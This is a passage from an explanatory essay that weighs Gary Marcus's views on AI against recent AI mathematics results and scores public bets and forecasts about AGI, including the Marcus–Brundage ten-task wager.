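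Marcus's point about mathlib depends on which version of the proof one counts. Alpöge's code was about eight times as long as the library it relied on, so most of the formal mathematics was new. Within a week, though, Anthropic had used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196*. The shorter proof is under 4% of mathlib's length, which makes the library look much more important. Mathlib also resembles the large store of explicit knowledge that Marcus recommended in 2020. Mathlib has been far more useful than CYC, the attempt to write down common sense, probably because mathematical terms have exact definitions and most everyday terms don't.

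The comparison with Deep Blue is less convincing. Marcus wrote that he had not heard of any new techniques in the proof. But Alpöge had said that one of Claude's suggestions, about how many times to repeat a step called a theta lift, was enough to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". By November 22 Rubinstein had a 265-page draft that explained part of the argument in more traditional terms, though it still assumed thirteen essential claims.

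An earlier result counts against brute force more directly. The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, states that if a map defined by polynomials changes volumes by the same nonzero factor everywhere, one can always undo it, so two points can never land in the same place. In July 2026 Alpöge announced a counterexample that Anthropic's model Fable had found. Its factor is −2 everywhere, yet three different points land in the same place (Fortune, 2026). Anyone can check this with ordinary algebra, so the result didn't depend on Lean. The mathematician Terence Tao thought it "highly unlikely" that brute force had located the counterexample, as quoted in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. Most of OpenAI's October results were also general proofs rather than counterexamples, which a program might find by trying enough candidates.

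Andrew Lampinen, an AI researcher who studied under McClelland, replies to Marcus differently. He argues that networks using outside symbol systems fulfil an old connectionist idea. In 1986, McClelland, Hinton and their colleagues discussed how people multiply large numbers on paper, an example Browning and LeCun also used in 2022. The mind only has to recognize familiar patterns, and the marks on the paper keep track of the rest. On this view, a network that writes out a proof is doing what connectionists always thought people did, so connectionists concede nothing to Marcus by accepting its use of symbols.

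This describes the 2025 Olympiad results very well, because the models had only their own written steps to work with. It fits Lean less well, because Lean, unlike paper, applies rules itself and rejects a step that breaks one. Marcus can fairly call a network working with Lean a hybrid, and Lampinen can fairly answer that connectionists never objected to symbols outside the network. Both could accept everything known about the Riemann proof.

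### Will it work outside mathematics?

In his post on the Riemann hypothesis, Marcus said he had correctly predicted in 2024 that methods relying on verification would help more in mathematics than elsewhere. So far the evidence supports him. Patel, introducing an interview with the mathematics video maker Grant Sanderson, said that AI was progressing faster in mathematics than in any other field. Programming, where tests can show whether code works, has also advanced very quickly.

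But this prediction does not distinguish Marcus's position from the scaling camp's. Developers train reasoning models on problems with checkable answers, so anyone who knew the method could expect models to improve on such problems first. Jacob Hilton, for example, argued in *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* that AI could become far better than people at mathematics while doing relatively little of the economy's other work. The prediction would favor Marcus more if networks had made little progress on tasks without checkable answers, but they also got much better at drawing unusual scenes and at practical reasoning.

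Commentators also disagree about what counts as checkable. Marcus was thinking of formal proof, which is hard to get outside mathematics. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI for decades, used a looser standard, which a computer chip or a training method can meet without a formal proof. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he wrote that the methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI.

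Formal proof has some uses outside mathematics. Linford (2026), in *Open checking certifies a Riemann proof made with Claude*, lists a November result in which Google DeepMind took four weeks to prove key guarantees of the Signal protocol, which encrypts private messages. This approach suits software when people can state exactly what the software should do. Marcus has a stronger case in business, where it is often hard to say what a correct answer would be. He quotes the journalist Jeremy Kahn's remark that solving the Riemann hypothesis "doesn't help you negotiate a contract better".

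### Szegedy's forecasts and Litt's bet

Christian Szegedy, a computer scientist known for his work on image recognition, predicted in 2019 that within a decade a computer would match or exceed the best human mathematicians at solving problems. In 2022 he changed the date to 2026. He expected much of the progress to come from autoformalization, in which AI translates ordinary mathematics into formal language. A program can then check the results, and a network can learn from the ones that pass.

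Szegedy does not fully belong to either camp. He was much more optimistic about networks than Marcus was, but in TWIML AI's *Autoformalization and Verifiable Superintelligence with Christian Szegedy* (2025) he contrasted the error-prone reasoning of language models with the provably correct reasoning of formal systems. He later joined Math Inc, a company that works on formal mathematics.

Szegedy made a bet with Marcus in October 2022 and discussed his forecast with Chollet in 2024. Audible's description of a podcast with Szegedy, *Inside xAI, and the Bet on AI Math*, refers to a bet with Chollet that AI would reach the level of a superhuman mathematician by 2026. The terms of these bets are not public, so outsiders cannot tell who won.

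The forecast was remarkably good. In July, Metaculus forecasters had expected the Riemann hypothesis to remain unsolved until the 2040s, and a week before Alpöge's announcement they still expected it to take until about 2035. Whether AI was "superhuman" by late 2026 depends on the standard. Hilton defines vastly superhuman mathematical AI as a system that would settle, within a few hours, any problem for which a human mathematician could find a proof in about ten years. In October, OpenAI's model fully solved about 6% of the problems it was given, with a few hours for each, although many of the others might also have taken people longer than ten years.

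Litt's bet had clearer terms, and neither bettor was prominent in either camp. In March 2025 he bet Tamay Besiroglu, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, that by 2030 no AI would be able to write number theory papers on its own that were as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals. Litt would judge the quality himself. He stood to win $250 or lose $750, so the bet was fair if the chance of AI succeeding was 25%.

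Litt conceded in August 2026, less than 18 months later. No AI had yet met the terms, but he expected one to do so very soon. In Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, he said he had expected a model able to write one *Annals* paper to be able to write any of them. Instead, the models did excellent work in a small part of mathematics. He had also expected them to need more of the skills human mathematicians use. He thought they still lacked many of those skills but could often do without them because they were so far ahead of people in other ways, such as how much they knew.

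## Wagers and forecasts about general intelligence

Litt and Besiroglu bet on one branch of mathematics, but Marcus preferred to bet on general intelligence as a whole. He started with Elon Musk, who told Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey at the end of May 2022 that he expected AGI by 2029. The next day, Marcus offered Musk a $100,000 bet that it would not arrive by then.

### Five tasks for 2029

Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, described AGI as flexible, general intelligence with "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind who helped give the term its current meaning, said he was happy with this. But a definition like that can't settle a bet, so Marcus adapted a list of tasks that he and Davis had just written for the forecasting site Metaculus:

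- watch a movie and say accurately what is going on, including the characters' conflicts and motives
- read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text
- work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language, without just gluing existing libraries together
- turn arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

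Musk would win if AI could do at least three of these tasks in 2029. Marcus thought one or two would not be enough to call a system general. In June 2024 he added that a single system had to do all three.

Marcus was confident that AGI would not arrive within seven years, mainly because of unusual cases. Companies can collect plenty of data about ordinary situations but little about rare ones, where people fall back on reasoning. For example, a few weeks before his forecast, a Tesla on its way to its owner had driven into a $3 million jet at a mostly empty airport. Marcus also thought that AGI would need several new techniques, and that seven years might be too short to invent and combine them. He guaranteed that in 2022 and 2023 Tesla would not ship a car that could drive itself anywhere, and he was right.

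Vivek Wadhwa, a technology writer and entrepreneur, matched the $100,000, and within days other supporters raised the total to $500,000. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) report in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* that the writer Kevin Kelly offered to host the bet on the Long Now Foundation's website. They told Musk to take the bet or admit that his forecasts were hunches. Musk did not respond.

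Musk might well have won the bet. In January 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance that AI would do more than two of the five tasks before 2030, with 99% for the novel task and 90% for the proof task. By December 2026, AI could already translate very difficult proofs, and it could discuss novels and films well enough that people would argue over whether it had passed. But Musk could win with a system that couldn't cook or write reliable software, so the bet's pass rule was easier to satisfy than Marcus's own definition of AGI.

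### "Smarter than any one human"

In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human" around the end of 2025, and that within five years its total computing would exceed that of all humans. He based this on new software and on AI hardware, which he thought was growing tenfold every six to nine months.

Marcus offered to bet $1 million against the first part of Musk's forecast. As Marcus recounts in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, the investor Damion Hankejh offered moments later to raise the stake to $10 million. Musk ignored both offers.

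The forecast failed. Jessica Taylor, a researcher who scores AI predictions every year, called it "mostly false" in *2025 in AI predictions*, though she added that AI's uneven abilities make such forecasts hard to judge. By the end of 2025, some models could beat nearly everyone at contest mathematics. But when ARC-AGI-3 came out three months later, the best models still failed almost completely at games that people could solve, so they were not "smarter than any one human" in any reasonable sense.

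Musk moved the date of his forecast. Taylor quotes him saying in 2025 that superintelligence might come that year and would come in 2026 "for sure". In August 2026 he told the head of the software company Vercel that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. According to Free Press Journal's *AI Will Do Anything Digital At A Superhuman Level By 2027-End* (2026), the forecast covered coding, research, writing, legal work and design, but not physical labor. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) complained that the press kept repeating such forecasts without mentioning the earlier ones. He had offered Musk another million-dollar bet and again received no reply.

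Musk's record is poor, but underestimating AI progress has recently been more common than overestimating it. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Most people had expected too little, including AI researchers and people with excellent records of predicting world events. Leaders of AI companies had expected slightly too much, and what they predicted for the next six months typically took six to 18 months. If Musk's 20-month forecast from 2024 also took up to three times as long, it would come true by the spring of 2029, close to the date he gave Dorsey.

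### The bet with Miles Brundage

Marcus finally found an opponent in Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI in October 2024 after six years. They announced their terms on December 30, 2024. If AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses; otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses.

Let p be the chance that AI does at least eight. Brundage breaks even when

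2,000 × p = 20,000 × (1 − p),

which gives p = 20,000 / 22,000, or about 91%. He therefore needs to be very sure of winning, while Marcus comes out ahead on average if AI has more than a 9% chance of falling short. Someone who thought that Brundage would probably win could still sensibly take Marcus's side. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, warn readers not to infer Marcus's own confidence from the odds.

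Both men also promised to donate their full stakes whoever wins, so charities will get $22,000 and the winner will choose which ones. This does not change the break-even point, because Brundage could be certain of directing his own $20,000 without the bet, and with it he has probability p of directing $22,000.

Marcus and Brundage dropped the cooking task from the 2022 list so that the result would not depend on robotics, and added six tasks to the remaining four. They describe four of the ten as within reach of ordinary adults, two as requiring an expert, and four as at the limit of what the best people can do. The last group includes Pulitzer-caliber books, Oscar-caliber screenplays and Nobel-caliber discoveries. Brundage wins only if AI completes at least eight of the ten tasks, so it must manage at least one of those three.

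If the tasks were independent and equally hard, AI would need about an 89% chance at each to have a 91% chance of completing at least eight. But some tasks are harder than others, and success at one can make success at another more likely. A model good enough to write a great novel could probably answer questions about one easily.

The two men will agree on a panel of judges, who may consult anyone and take months to decide. The judges will assess what is technically feasible with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. A task can count even if nobody has built a system for it. Developers may tailor a system to a task to some degree but may not use ten completely separate systems.

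The table gives a rough status for each task in December 2026. The panel could reasonably disagree with several of the ratings.

| Task | Status | What the judges must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new movie, explain it and know when to laugh | Arguable | How many mistakes to allow |
| Read a new novel and reliably answer questions about it | Arguable | How many mistakes to allow |
| Write short biographies and obituaries as good as those in The New York Times | Arguable | Mostly taste |
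| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | Arguable | Which games to use |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Arguable | How persuasive a brief must be |
| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Unmet | How hard to look for bugs |
| Write Pulitzer-caliber fiction and nonfiction | Unmet | Taste |
| Write Oscar-caliber screenplays | Unmet | Taste |
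| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber discoveries | Arguable | Whether mathematics counts |
| Translate proofs from 20 papers into formal language | Met | Which papers to choose |

### Proofs, games and discoveries

The original mathematics task covered any proof in the literature. Litt raised concerns about this, and after he and Davis discussed it, the bettors made the task easier. The AI must now successfully translate all of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, whose proofs may rely only on theorems and definitions that formal libraries already contain or that take a limited amount of extra reading to reach. That is still a strict standard, since a system that succeeded on 95% of papers would translate all 20 only 36% of the time.

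Anthropic's computer-checked proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis were much harder than the bet's task of translating published proofs into a form a computer can check. In September 2026, an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) explains that OpenAI then used GPT-6 Astra to formalize and verify the proof. No public test has used the bet's 20 papers, but the terms concern what is feasible, and by that standard AI can do the task. The judges may still have difficulty because published proofs sometimes contain mistakes, and a faithful translation of a faulty proof would not pass the checker.

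The video game task is also close. GPT-6.2 Astra solved all of ARC-AGI-3's games using the software adapted to it, but those games are short and simple, and the bet covers "almost any" new game. The researcher Ajeya Cotra gave results for longer games in Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026), where she scored her own forecasts for the year. In May, Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* after about 112,000 steps over several months. In June, Anthropic's Fable finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours, which Cotra thought was not far from what a typical ten-year-old would need.

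Neither Pokémon game is new, and models were probably trained on a lot of text about both. On the more recent card game *Slay the Spire 2*, agents won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 at a higher one, even with software designed for the game. A good player would do much better, but the bet requires only the basics and solving some original puzzles. If the judges choose slow, turn-based games, AI might already pass. Fast action games would be a harder test, because current models take time to think before each move.

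The task about scientific discoveries looked like one of the hardest in 2024, but it is now Brundage's best chance at one of the three prize-caliber tasks. Alpöge's guidance probably rules out the Riemann hypothesis, because the terms allow "little or no human involvement". Navier–Stokes and OpenAI's October results are better candidates, but they are mathematics, and the terms call for "scientific discoveries". There is no Nobel Prize for mathematics, although "Nobel-caliber" could refer to quality. The requirement that the discoveries be "paradigm-shifting" is a more serious obstacle. A proof of a conjecture that most experts already believed settles a question, but it doesn't change how people think about the subject unless its method does. Judges who wanted a new theory of some part of nature would not accept these results.

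### Reading, writing and code

Marcus first proposed the movie task in The New Yorker in 2014. Taylor thought AI could "perhaps" pass the reading task even at the end of 2025. It is unclear whether AI is reliable enough to pass either task. The movie task's terms rule out "making up anything that didn't actually happen", so if the judges took this literally, one invented scene in an otherwise excellent summary would be a failure. Most people leaving a cinema would sometimes fail by that standard too. The judges could settle the matter fairly by asking a group of ordinary viewers the same questions.

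Obituaries and legal briefs need both accuracy and style. Accuracy should be manageable for both. A program can look up every case a brief cites, so a system that checks its own citations need not invent any. Courts have repeatedly punished lawyers since 2023 for filing briefs with cases made up by chatbots, but in most of these episodes nobody had checked the citations, so they don't show what a careful system could do. The terms for obituaries rule out only "obvious hallucinations". Style is harder to judge. Cotra, who uses AI agents heavily, referred in August to "how poor AI agents' writing still is", but she was talking about research papers, where clear explanation matters most, so this is only indirect evidence about obituaries.

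Cotra also gave AI a 20% chance of producing a work of interactive fiction, in which the reader's choices affect the story, from one paragraph of instructions. The work could be either a text adventure with ten hours of play as good as *Counterfeit Monkey*, an admired example, or a visual novel clearly better than another favorite of hers. In August this was "pretty clearly not met yet". A Pulitzer-winning book is a higher standard, and the bet requires both fiction and nonfiction. Human juries also disagree about prizes, and very few living writers could pass this test. A panel could at least read AI manuscripts mixed in with recent finalists, without knowing which were which.

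The code task is harder than it looks. Models routinely write programs much longer than 10,000 lines, but the terms require them to write "bug-free" code "reliably", a standard most professional programmers don't meet. AGI Society lists a score of 57.9% for GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents on command-line tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, and that none met the standard it expects of employees. Neither result measures bugs in long programs, but both suggest that the best models still make too many mistakes to be called reliable.

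Formal proof could help here, but the bet allows a non-expert to describe an app in ordinary language, and the system may then prove that its code meets a specification that is not quite what the person wanted.

By these ratings, AI could do one task in December 2026 and arguably six others. Brundage needs eight, so he would have lost at that point even if the judges had given him every doubtful case. He has another year. The code task is probably the easiest of the remaining three to add, but he would still need all six doubtful tasks as well.

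The available forecasts of the result are old. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance. At that probability, the bet would cost the charities he prefers about $16,000 on average. Todd found that forecasters of this kind have tended to underestimate AI, so the figure may have been too low, but the odds make sense only if it was far too low. Brundage wrote in 2025 that he expected, "very roughly", AI that was clearly superhuman in most respects by the end of 2027. He could be right and still lose the bet if prize-winning books and perfect code are among the exceptions.

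### September 2026

Marcus, who counts more strictly, wrote on September 2, 2026, that the number of the ten tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the next day. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) wrote that the model was, by several reports, a genuine advance, but repeated that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded on any of the ten tasks.

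Marcus found it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that Astra, an OpenAI product, had built and manipulated symbolic models of the world in the notes it wrote while playing ARC Prize's games. He said the key question was how robust this ability was. His bet with Brundage depends only on which tasks a system can complete, so if one completed eight of them using symbolic notes, it would support his view that deep learning needs symbols, but he would still lose $2,000.

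Greg Brockman of OpenAI called Astra's release the start of "the AGI era" and said, speaking for himself, "I do think we're there". On September 6 Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived." AGI Society, an organization of researchers, points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. Marcus replied to Huang within hours, pointing to the ten tasks and saying Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

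The research firm Forrester thought Marcus was unfairly changing the criteria for AGI. Its *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* notes that he had helped write a different definition, and argues that several of the ten tasks look more like tests of superintelligence. A reader commenting on the original announcement had made much the same point, adding that Marcus had probably got a good deal.

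The complaint about difficulty is fair, since nobody expects an ordinary intelligent person to win a Pulitzer or a Nobel. But Marcus had not changed the tasks in response to Astra. He and Brundage had published them 20 months earlier, and Brundage, who was betting on AI, had accepted them. They also agreed only that success on eight tasks would be strong evidence of generality, so a system that succeeded on fewer could still be general. The bigger change came between the two bets. In 2022 Marcus would have conceded AGI to Musk for three tasks out of five, and none of the five involved winning a prize.

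### Marcus's predictions for 2025

On January 1, 2025, two days after announcing the bet, Marcus published *25 AI Predictions for 2025*. He was highly confident of 17, moderately confident of six and not very confident of two. In the same post he admitted he had been "flat out wrong about investors". He had doubted that OpenAI would get another big funding round, but it then raised money at a valuation of over $150 billion.

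A year later, in *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*, Marcus counted 16 of the 17 high-confidence predictions as correct. They included his predictions that there would be no AGI in 2025, that hallucinations and reasoning errors would persist, that AI agents would be far from reliable outside narrow uses, and that AI would replace few if any radiologists. He had also predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks in the Brundage bet that year. Taylor independently scored only this one of his 2025 predictions and agreed that it was correct.

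Marcus did well to get 16 of 17 predictions right, but many of them were easy. In more than half, he predicted that something would continue, such as copyright lawsuits, high power consumption or weak regulation in the United States. He also described his confidence as "high" instead of giving a number, so nobody can check whether he was as accurate as he expected to be. A few predictions were riskier because prominent people were saying the opposite, and on these Marcus had the better judgment. Musk expected superhuman AI by the end of the year. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, which Taylor scored as false in any sense that matters.

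His own count left out the eight predictions he had been less sure of, which had more mixed results. He wrote that 2025 "could well be the year" in which the valuations of major AI companies started to fall, but OpenAI's roughly tripled between October 2024 and October 2025. He expected neurosymbolic AI to become much more prominent, and by his broad definition it did, since models that ran code became common. He also predicted, with low confidence, a large cyberattack in which generative AI played an important part. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to do most of the work in attacks on about 30 organizations, and these attacks arguably qualify.

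Taylor found that most of the 2025 forecasts in the collection expected too much of AI, while Todd found that almost everyone expected too little. They studied different people and periods. Taylor gathered notable predictions, which tend to come from enthusiasts, and stopped at the end of 2025. Todd included ordinary forecasters and most of 2026, when progress was faster. Marcus's caution therefore helped his forecasts for 2025 but was riskier for 2026.

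For 2026 Marcus predicted that AGI would not arrive that year or the next, that household robots would be "all demo and very little product", and that work on world models and hybrid systems would increase. The robot forecast looks right. That September, Brooks told Marcus that no humanoid robots in use were "even on the same continent as 1% as productive as a human". Marcus's remark that many would agree scaling had reached diminishing returns was less accurate. Models improved very quickly over the following year, though better training methods and software contributed along with scale. His seventh prediction was that his forecasts would do worse in 2026 than in 2025, because researchers had become more open to new ideas.
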